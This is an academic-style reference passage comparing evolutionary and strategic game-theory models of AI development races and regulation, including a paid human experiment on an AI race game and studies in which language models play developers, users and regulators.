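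Vigilance tends to decline once it has reduced misconduct. Regulators funded by bounties stop enforcing when developers are careful, and users who pay for checks stop checking. The same happens in Li and colleagues' model when the government's benefits depend on there being misinformation to prevent. In each case, the reward for vigilance depends on the misconduct that vigilance removes. Because this result recurs with different actors, it is one of the more robust predictions in this literature, although vigilance can last if its rewards continue when nothing goes wrong.

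Other conclusions change when a single payoff changes:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alalawi and colleagues, without rewards | A regulator loses more than 1 by not enforcing | Enforcement takes over, and Safe pays once a third of users adopt |
| Alalawi and colleagues, conditional trust | Enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5 | The safe outcome stops being stable |
| Bashir and colleagues | The penalty rises from 0.1 to more than 0.5 | Safe AI becomes stable even if nobody checks |
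| Li and colleagues | Governments benefit only from preventing false content | Regulation stops when all content is true, unless $R_2$ exceeds its cost |

Users' net payoff from unsafe AI matters in a similar way. In all three models, weak enforcement leads to unsafe AI, which nobody uses if it leaves them worse off than having no AI, and everybody uses if it leaves them better off.

That number covers only the harm to users. A system that helps its users commit fraud, for example, may benefit them while harming others, and users then have no reason of their own to punish a lax regulator. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a conditional user in Alalawi and colleagues' model gives up a benefit of 2 each time the regulator is lax and the developer is Unsafe. Users who adopt anyway would earn more, so their strategy would spread. Conditional trust is therefore a better safeguard against products that harm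 their users than against products that harm other people.

These models also leave out most of the race. A developer who plays Safe pays a fixed cost, an eighth of its revenue in Alalawi and colleagues' examples, but doesn't fall behind a rival. In a short race at $p_r = 0.5$, taking precautions would make a developer facing an Unsafe rival give up three-quarters of what a Safe team earns against another Safe team. A fine of 1.5 easily deters violations when precautions cost 0.5, but could be far too small if taking precautions means losing the prize. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully capture race dynamics. They suggest modelling companies' moves to places with lighter regulation, which would weaken enforcement further.

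## Do other kinds of game theory reach the same conclusions?

Economists and political scientists usually model technology races with players who calculate their best response to one another instead of copying whoever earns more. A prediction that holds for both strategic players and imitators doesn't depend on how developers make decisions. The table compares the two approaches on six questions. Calculations below without a named source are original to this reference.

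| Question | Strategic players | Imitators | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do more competitors make a race more dangerous? | Usually | Yes, if the winner takes everything and nobody inherits a failed team's prize | Yes |
| Does a larger prize make it more dangerous? | Yes, up to a limit | Yes in long races, no in short ones | Partly |
| Does one developer's commitment to safety make its rivals more careful? | Yes, but only slightly if there are many rivals | No, except on networks with hubs | No |
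| Is a race safer if competitors know who is ahead? | It depends on enmity and on how much a small lead matters | All developers are equally capable | Evolutionary models can't say |
| Can a less dangerous technology lead to more disasters? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a weak rule reduce safety? | Yes, if it binds only one firm in a supply chain | The models have no supply chain | Evolutionary models can't say |

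### More competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model to which Bova and colleagues later added a windfall clause. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. Enmity, $e$, measures how much teams mind a rival winning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $M$. When $M$ is small, a team can easily make up for low capability by skimping on safety.

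Suppose that $n$ teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and all choose the same safety level $q$. Each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $d$ raises its chance of winning by $d/M$, and winning instead of losing is worth $qe$. It also adds $d$ to the chance of disaster, but only if it wins, so the expected loss is $d/n$. The gain and the loss balance when

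$$q = \frac{M}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1, and the probability of disaster is $1 - q$. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but carelessness improves its chances as much as before.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $M = 2$ and $e = 1$, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

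| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the less capable teams take the risks and seldom win in a large field. If capability matters a lot and enmity is moderate ($M = 5$, $e = 0.5$), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

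Other models also find that extra competitors are dangerous, but for different reasons. In the standard race model, one Unsafe team is enough to beat every careful team to the prize. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

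*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two incentives to race. The first is that a lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. The second is that it bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would destroy every lab's stake. In Gan's main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If the labs follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the probability is about 4%.

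The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then adjusts the contest for the prize until labs in the model choose that speed. The model's results are estimates of how much each incentive matters. Removing the contest first would close over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability, or 69% if the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%. Averaged over both orders of removing the two incentives, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap when that risk is 75% and 44% when it is 25%.

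Most of the other models give the whole prize to the winner. In the standard race model, dividing the prize in proportion to speed removes the effect of adding teams. Gan's result suggests that some of the effect would remain even with no prize to win, because each lab would still ignore the danger it creates for the others.

### A larger prize

Armstrong and colleagues set the value of success at 1 and the value of disaster at 0, so a larger prize can only appear in their model as greater enmity. If a team gets $V$ from winning, $L$ from a rival's success and $D$ from a disaster, then

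$$e = \frac{V - L}{V - D}.$$

Suppose that losing is worth 0 and a disaster costs 1. Enmity is then 0.5 if the prize is worth 1 and 0.8 if it is worth 4. If $M = 1$ and neither of two teams knows its own or the other's capability, they take every precaution when the prize is 1 and run a 37.5% risk of disaster when it is 4. As the prize grows further, enmity approaches 1 and the risk approaches 50%.

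In a short race in the standard model, the size of the prize does not affect either threshold. Enmity is already close to 1, because a team gets almost nothing whether it loses or suffers a setback. In a long race, a larger prize makes developers more reckless, because it outweighs the revenue they earn along the way. The two approaches' predictions therefore differ only for short races, and only because Han and colleagues assume that a team that suffers a setback loses only its winnings.

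That assumption also hides one of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' main results, that firms may race even when achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose five firms have equal chances of winning a prize of 10, which is awarded only if there is no catastrophe. There is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 20, and one firm's withdrawal wouldn't change that chance. A firm that races expects to lose 4.6 and one that withdraws expects to lose 6, although no firm would lose anything if nobody raced.

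Imitators can end up in the same position when a setback takes away more than the winnings. In the variant discussed earlier, one team's setback ruins both teams, and each also loses an amount equal to the prize. Two Unsafe teams then have a negative expected payoff when the setback probability is above 0.18, but imitation still favours Unsafe up to 0.33.

### One developer's promise

According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, and that this can leave every company better off. Armstrong and colleagues' model produces the same effect, but the effect depends heavily on the number of rivals.

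When $M = 1$, $e = 1$ and neither of two teams knows either team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team commits to a safety level of 1, the other's best response is 0.82. The risk falls to 12%, and the committed team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

With five teams, each starts at a safety level of 0.2. If one team commits to full safety, it almost never wins, so the other four race nearly as if it weren't there and choose a safety level of about 0.25. The risk falls only from 80% to about 75%, while the committed team's expected payoff drops from 0.04 to almost zero.

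Gan also finds that when one lab adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and under some prize structures they may not slow at all. He applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

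In the standard race model, one permanently Safe developer has little effect on the others in a well-mixed population, largely because developers can choose only Safe or Unsafe. If two Safe developers earn 1 each and the probability of a setback is 0.5, a developer gains 0.75 by choosing Unsafe instead of Safe against an Unsafe rival, and 0.5 against a Safe one. The rival's commitment to Safe therefore reduces the gain from choosing Unsafe by a third. A developer that could adjust its effort by degrees might slow down a little in response, but one with only two options still chooses Unsafe.

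The two approaches agree more closely about promises that bind everyone. Gan's common rule and Han and colleagues' enforceable pledges both work because no participant can get ahead by breaking the agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact that needs no outside enforcer, in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. By contrast, Rewarders in the evolutionary model ask for nothing in return, and free riders displace them.

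### Knowing who is ahead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is always safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity. At maximum enmity, publishing every team's capability never makes the race safer. At $e = 0.5$ and $M = 0.5$, publishing them lowers the risk of disaster from 78% to 67%.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. When states learn one another's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In this model, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance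 of winning. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, also notes that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability.

Much of the difference between these results comes from how decisive a small lead is in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score wins however small its lead, so a team with a close rival has a strong reason to skimp on safety.

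*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines how a state's position affects its behaviour. Two states gradually learn about a technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A more capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by $e$, which is less than 1.

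A state that is far behind, or that doesn't much mind losing, waits until it catches up before cutting corners, so a close race is more dangerous. But if enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners while behind because it has no other chance of winning, and the risk falls when it catches up.

Evolutionary models of the standard race can't be used to test any of this, because their developers are equally capable and even the Conditionally Safe strategy responds only to a rival's last action, not to which team is ahead. The models do cover a separate question, information about conduct, such as whether a rival has skipped precautions or broken a pledge. Secrecy can do harm there. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, as Gan summarises it, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

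### Safer technology, more disasters

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because it encourages states to use versions they would otherwise have avoided. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk of disaster below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and above 20% there is one in which the leader waits too. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore lead both states to deploy a version when they might otherwise have waited.

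These figures are for the safest equilibrium at each level of risk, so they apply only if the states coordinate on it. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the total risk.

The standard race model has the same property, although Han and colleagues don't present it this way. In short races with their usual parameter values, developers are almost always Safe in the long run when the setback probability is 0.80 and almost always Unsafe when it is 0.75. Lowering the danger of corner-cutting by 5 percentage points therefore raises the share of races that end in a setback from nearly zero to about three-quarters. The agreement between the two models is fairly strong evidence that the effect doesn't depend on how actors decide. But the jump is abrupt in both because actors choose among a few fixed options.

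### A rule for one firm in the chain

Many companies build products on AI models that other companies have developed. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model an upstream developer that first brings a technology to safety level $\beta_0$ and a downstream firm that then raises it to $\beta_1$. Safer products earn more revenue, which the firms share. In their simplest example, revenue is $\beta_1$, and the firms' costs are $\beta_0^2$ and $(\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$. If they split revenue equally, legal minimums have these effects:

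| Legal minimum | Upstream safety | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38, downstream only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49, downstream only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1, downstream only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the law sets a minimum of 0.38, the upstream developer can stop investing in safety because the downstream firm must do the work. The product is then about a quarter less safe than it would be without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue, some rule of this kind makes the product less safe.

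In this version of the model, a rule can backfire only if it requires less safety than the firms would provide anyway. A regulator could make this mistake by writing existing practice into law with a small margin for error, but not by requiring a real improvement. However, a strict rule for the downstream firm alone can eliminate its profit. When both firms must meet minimum safety levels, each can rely on the other's effort, and both can earn more than they would without regulation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

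The evolutionary models don't include a supply chain, so they don't contradict this result. Imitation would probably lead to the same outcome, because an upstream developer that stopped investing under the weak rule would earn more and others would copy it. The nearest parallel is in Alalawi and colleagues' model, where enforcement drops when the fine is larger, although safety doesn't fall on average.

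### Rival states and shared disasters

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China. In a single round, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes to the model, and each addition makes the rivalry worse.

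The result for repeated play is surprising because the threat of retaliation often sustains cooperation in repeated games. The evolutionary models support both this result and the usual expectation, since the Conditionally Safe strategy does well in long races but not in short ones.

Root finds that cumulative shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could make cooperation possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about catastrophe, because of the equal losses described earlier. It also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that greater existential risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing that risk. Shared danger could still restrain a state that expects its own caution to make a disaster less likely.

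### The trade-off that the race models share

In all these race models, going faster means being less safe, or at least having less time to learn how to be safe. If precautions caused no delay and cost little money, teams in both the standard race model and Armstrong and colleagues' model would take them regardless of how many rivals they had. The models' agreement about the effect of extra competitors is therefore weak evidence about industries where safety and speed don't conflict.

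Some strategic models allow the trade-off between speed and safety to change. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can then put more into both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states learn over time until they can deploy the technology without any danger, so they have a reason to wait that developers in the standard race model don't have.

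In Gan's model, delay doesn't always help. Part of the danger comes from training more powerful systems and part from using them. A slower pace gives researchers more time to learn about safety, but it also prolongs the use of systems that are already dangerous. If all the danger came from use, and only safety knowledge could lower the rate of danger, slowing down would increase the total risk.

In a version of Laufer and colleagues' model, firms invest in both safety and performance, and work on one can make the other cheaper or more expensive. When work on each makes the other more expensive, firms often specialise, with one providing the safety and the other the performance. When work on each makes the other cheaper and the law sets minimum safety levels for both firms, they make their products safer than the law requires.

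## Do people, or language models in their place, behave as the models predict?

In the network experiments described earlier, people played a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment in which people played the AI race game for real money. Calculations below without a named source are this reference's own.

### An AI race played for money

The experimenters recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each person played one race against one stranger, and both read in the instructions that they represented companies competing for "technological supremacy".

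In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the treatment's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk when the maximum was 60%.

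The single-round payoffs match those given earlier for the standard race model without detection. They range from 0.6 for a Safe player facing an Unsafe one to 2.4 for the Unsafe player.

The prize is worth about 11 points per round, compared with total revenue of 4, so this race is closer to the model's short races than to its long ones. Over a whole race with maximum risk $p$, Fernández Domingos and Han calculate these expected earnings:

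| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe** | $121.6(1-p)$ | $68(1-p)$ |

Two Safe players do better than two Unsafe ones once the maximum risk exceeds 13%. Always Safe is risk dominant when $59 + 5.4 > 189.6(1-p)$, which means the maximum risk $p$ must be above 66%. The predicted switch from Unsafe to Safe therefore falls between the 60% and 90% treatments. Adding Conditionally Safe doesn't change this. With 100 players and $\beta = 0.1$, a population using the three standard strategies is almost always Unsafe at 60% and almost always Safe at 90%.

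### No difference between 60% and 90%

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypothesis that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about equally often, 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The standardised difference, which divides the gap by the spread between participants, was −0.03.

The null result doesn't rule out a small effect, but the experiment was large enough to detect the near-complete switch that the model predicts. The 95% confidence interval extends about six percentage points either side of the observed difference, or about eight if the two players in each pair behaved identically.

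Players who calculate their payoffs might have good reason not to switch. Fernández Domingos and Han show that if only the two unconditional strategies are available, the race is a stag hunt at any maximum risk between about 52% and 92%. A player who expects their rival to play Unsafe then does best by playing Unsafe too, at both 60% and 90% risk. The result is therefore compatible with the payoffs if players' expectations of their rivals stayed the same, but it counts against using risk dominance to predict how people will play a single race.

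The other registered hypotheses concerned attitudes to risk. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Their choices did not significantly predict how often they played Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reanalyses the data, reports a correlation of −0.015. It also finds that people with different attitudes to risk tended to follow different patterns of play, even though they chose Unsafe about equally often.

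Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, more often than when it was 60% or 90%. Both differences are statistically significant, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results, because a revised model predicted clearer differences at low risk, and collected its data from November 2024 onwards, after finishing the other two. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments are no longer significant.

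### Following the rival

After finding no support for either main hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. People were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the fullest regression, if a participant had just played Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe 50% of the time, the figure is about 65% when the rival had just played Unsafe. This fits the network experiments, where people responded to what their neighbours did and not to what those neighbours earned.

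The regression planned in advance, which includes a separate baseline for each pair, gives a weaker result. The rival's last move raises the same 50% chance to only about 57%, an effect that is not quite significant ($p = 0.057$). The participant's own last move matters most in this regression, with people who had just played Unsafe less likely to do so again.

The two regressions may differ because the pair baselines absorb part of the effect the regressions are meant to measure. The experimenters matched strangers, so if the two players in a pair behave alike, one likely reason is that they have been copying each other for several rounds. The effect of the rival's last move is also larger among participants who had just played Unsafe. For them, the planned regression's coefficients imply a rise from 50% to about 64%, although the paper reports no test of that figure.

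Reciprocity is therefore the most credible of the exploratory findings, but it explains little of what any one person did. *Humans Are More Diverse* trained a statistical model to predict people's next move from both players' last moves, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in the predictions, far more than any other input. But the model's accuracy, averaged over Safe and Unsafe moves, was only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

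### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is stronger than the paper's regression results support. In the fullest regression, being ahead is associated with less Unsafe play, and the association is just significant ($p = 0.048$). It is not significant when the variable for the participant's first move is left out ($p = 0.113$). In a simpler regression without interactions, being ahead is associated with more Unsafe play.

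The result also depends on what happened in the previous round. The table's figures come from the coefficients of the fullest regression and the assumption that a participant who is level with the rival would choose Unsafe half the time.

| Previous round | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 43% |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | 48% |
| Only the participant played Unsafe | 54% |
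| Both played Unsafe | 55% |

People who had just played Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind. Those who had just played Unsafe were more likely to play it again if they were ahead. More than half of all moves were Unsafe, so the second pattern applies to the more common situation.

A player's position also depends partly on earlier choices, because playing Unsafe is the only way to get ahead. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions show associations, not causes. An experimenter could isolate the effect of falling behind by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

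### A strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies

Many participants opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival, which none of the three standard strategies does. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which plays Unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move.

The data give this strategy some support. *Humans Are More Diverse* sorted the participants into four groups by style of play. Half were in the largest group, whose members tended to open aggressively and then reciprocate, while 39% started cautiously. The groups overlap a good deal, so these shares are approximate.

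The new strategy does very well against Always Safe. It plays Unsafe once and then, because its rival played Safe, plays Safe for the rest of the race. It finishes half a step ahead, which is enough to win, as with the late shortcut described earlier. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, its chance of a setback averages only about 12%. Its expected score is about 97 points, compared with 59 for each player when both play Always Safe.

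At 90%, Conditionally Safe does best. Against an Unsafe rival, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it never wins and never faces a setback. It earns 16.6 points, whereas an Always Unsafe player facing the same rival earns 6.8 on average. This exemption from setbacks was questioned earlier in the standard race model, but here it was part of the rules.

With strong selection ($\beta = 2$), 100 players and a mutation rate of 2%, the four-strategy model predicts Unsafe play 99.2% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. The new strategy doesn't explain the null result, because the model still predicts the largest change between 60% and 90%, where the experiment found none, and almost no change between 10% and 60%, where the experiment found some.

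### What can three numbers tell apart?

Fernández Domingos and Han fit the data more closely by adding noise. They set the mutation rate at 5% and looked for the selection strength that best matched the median frequency of Unsafe play in each treatment. The best value was $\beta = 0.01$, at which a player has only a 62% chance of copying somebody who earned 50 points more.

They say this version reproduces both the small difference between 60% and 90% and the larger difference from 10%. The calculations below, which use their payoffs but assume a very large population, don't reproduce the small difference. A population of 100 should give similar figures. All rows except the first two are this reference's own.

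| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, average from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Four strategies, $\beta = 2$, 100 players | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Four strategies, $\beta = 0.01$ | 88% | 64% | 36% |
| Four strategies, $\beta = 0.002$ | 66% | 53% | 45% |
| Always Safe and Always Unsafe only, $\beta = 0.002$ | 62% | 51% | 44% |
| Four strategies, copying at random ($\beta = 0$) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

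Weaker selection brings the model's predictions closer to participants' behaviour, but mainly by bringing them closer to chance. If payoffs have no influence, the four strategies are equally common and half of all moves are Unsafe. In every treatment, the participants' share of Unsafe moves was within 14 percentage points of that level.

At $\beta = 0.002$, a model without conditional strategies gives almost the same three figures as the one with four, so the treatment averages can't show whether people use such strategies. The evidence that they do comes from the order of people's moves, which the evolutionary model was not fitted to. A better test would compare how often each model correctly predicts a participant's next move in races not used to fit it.

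The experiment also can't test whether people imitate success. Each participant played one race and never saw the results of other races, so nobody could copy a strategy that had earned more in them. When researchers fit an evolutionary model to such data, they assume that people arrive with habits shaped by earlier imitation. But people could produce the same averages in other ways, such as by guessing what their rival will do and making mistakes.

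The experiment's design limits how far its results apply to companies. The players were individuals competing for £2, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and everyone read the same instructions about winning a race for supremacy. Different wording might have led players to choose Unsafe more or less often.

### Language models as users, developers and regulators

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use large language models as players. *FAIRGAME* (2025) introduced software for this purpose. The researcher supplies the payoffs and a text template that explains the game. In every round, the software writes a prompt for each player with the rules, any description of the player's personality and the history so far (*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, 2025). *FAIRGAME* presents language models as tools for modelling human decisions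 that offer "opportunities for empirical validation".

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) used this software to play the game of users, developers and regulators from *Trust AI Regulation?*. A separate copy of a language model played each role, and the copies did not communicate. All three players were OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. The payoffs were those of the evolutionary model, with an enforcement cost of 0.5 or 5, and each game lasted one round or ten.

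The evolutionary model's main recommendation was conditional trust, under which users adopt AI only if the regulator is known to enforce the rules. In one-round games with conditional trust, the two language models disagreed about whether it works:

| Enforcement cost | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Users trust, developers are Safe, regulators enforce | Mostly the same | No trust, Unsafe developers, lax regulators |
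| 5 | No trust, Unsafe developers, lax regulators | More trust and compliance than predicted | No trust, Unsafe developers, lax regulators |

Each language model's behaviour matches the theory in one row but not the other. A researcher who tested only GPT-4o would have concluded that conditional trust promotes safety, and one who tested only Mistral Large would have concluded that it destroys trust.

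The results also changed with the length of the game. Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so. Cooperation among the players simulated by Mistral Large fell at first and then recovered, and these players now tended to trust and comply even under conditional trust.

A short description of one player's personality could affect the outcome as much as the payoffs. Buscemi and colleagues described one player at a time, for example calling the user risk-averse or risk-taking, in games with conditional trust, cheap enforcement and unsafe AI that slightly harmed users. With these descriptions, both language models mostly reached an outcome where users did not trust, developers played Unsafe and regulators were lax. GPT-4o had favoured the opposite outcome without the descriptions. Opposite personalities often led to the same result.

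Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the language models combine the payoffs with attitudes absorbed from their training text, such as public mistrust of institutions. They treat this as a hypothesis for later work. If it is correct, agreement between a language model and the theory could reflect what people have written about AI regulation rather than the incentives in the game.

### Adding the media

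Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, used the same two language models in a game with a fourth player, a commentator who can investigate developers or regulators. They ran only one-round games and gave no player a personality. They report that effective regulation and trustworthy AI emerge under some conditions, both in the games between language models and in the evolutionary analysis.

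Conditional trust left open where users get their information, and in the evolutionary half of the study they get it from commentators. If commentators always report accurately on developers, users learn to trust them and developers play Safe even though regulators don't enforce anything. If commentators report on regulators instead, the results resemble those of the earlier model, and developers again don't play Safe when enforcement costs 5 and users still benefit from unsafe AI.

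Commentators also have to gain from investigating. An investigation costs $c_I$. A commentator who skips it makes a wrong recommendation with probability $p_w$, and then misses a reputational benefit $b_I$ and suffers a loss $c_w$. If a share $y$ of users follow recommendations, investigating pays when

$$y\,p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.$$

With $p_w = 0.5$, $b_I = c_w = 1$ and $c_I = 0.5$, more than half of all users must pay attention. When Balabanova and colleagues made reputation matter little, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

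### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, language models played the same race as Fernández Domingos and Han's participants, so the two can be compared directly. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each produced 60 sequences of moves. The table covers the first five rounds for people and six of the models. Its last column shows how much of a statistical model's predictive weight came from the rival's previous move.

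| Player | Unsafe moves | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

A language model can match people on one measure and be quite unlike them on another. GPT-5.4-nano plays Unsafe at almost the same average rate as people, but it hardly responds to what its rival does. Claude Sonnet 5 responds to its rival much as people do but plays Unsafe less than half as often.

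Even a high weight on the rival's last move can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in essentially every round at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Because it raced against a copy of itself, its rival's last move only indicated the level of risk. If it played equally many races at each risk level, its average of 33% Unsafe play implies that it also played Safe at 60%. Like the evolutionary model, it switched abruptly from Unsafe to Safe as the risk rose, but at a much lower risk.

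The language models also varied less than people did. *Humans Are More Diverse* found eleven common patterns of play in the combined data, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 used two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. This matters for evolutionary models in particular because imitation can't change a population whose members all play the same way.

The study also ran races with three to five players, which bear on the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

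### Understanding the rules and reacting to the wording

A player whose moves look sensible may not understand the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race from past moves only 37% of the time, updated it correctly after a new move 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly 17% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but the study did not give this test to the seven models in its main comparison.

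Other changes left the rules alone and altered only how the prompt presented them:

- When the prompt told the same game through eight different stories, Qwen's Unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%. In a story about technology it was 0% at every level of risk, whereas the evolutionary model predicts a sharp switch.
- When the letters P and Q replaced the words Safe and Unsafe, the choice of story affected its behaviour if P meant Safe, but not if Q did.
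- When the prompt described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, Unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points from the most cautious description to the boldest, depending on the model.

The last result contrasts sharply with the finding for people, whose measured attitude to risk hardly affected how often they played Unsafe. A description in a prompt works as an instruction. So if a researcher describes a simulated company as "aggressive" and it then cuts corners, this shows that the language model followed the description, not that aggressive companies cut corners.

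Another test varies the scale of the payoffs, which acts like selection strength under the Fermi rule. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five language models in a prisoner's dilemma over 10,000 games, with ten payoff scales and prompts in five languages. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, cooperation depended on the model, the language and the scale, and could move in the opposite direction from the evolutionary prediction.

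### What a language model can test

Before an experiment with people, language models can reveal ambiguous instructions, show which rules are likely to cause confusion and suggest hypotheses at low cost. They are also the right subjects when the question is about AI agents themselves. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators may use such agents to help draft rules, and the disagreement between GPT-4o and Mistral Large is a clear reason not to rely on a single model.

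Games played by language models can't confirm that companies or people behave as an evolutionary model predicts. In the governance games, each role had only one player, so no player could copy a more successful peer and no strategy could spread through a population. Running more games reduces random error, but it doesn't make a language model behave more like a company. *Humans Are More Diverse* similarly uses the human data as a reference and does not treat language models as substitutes for participants.

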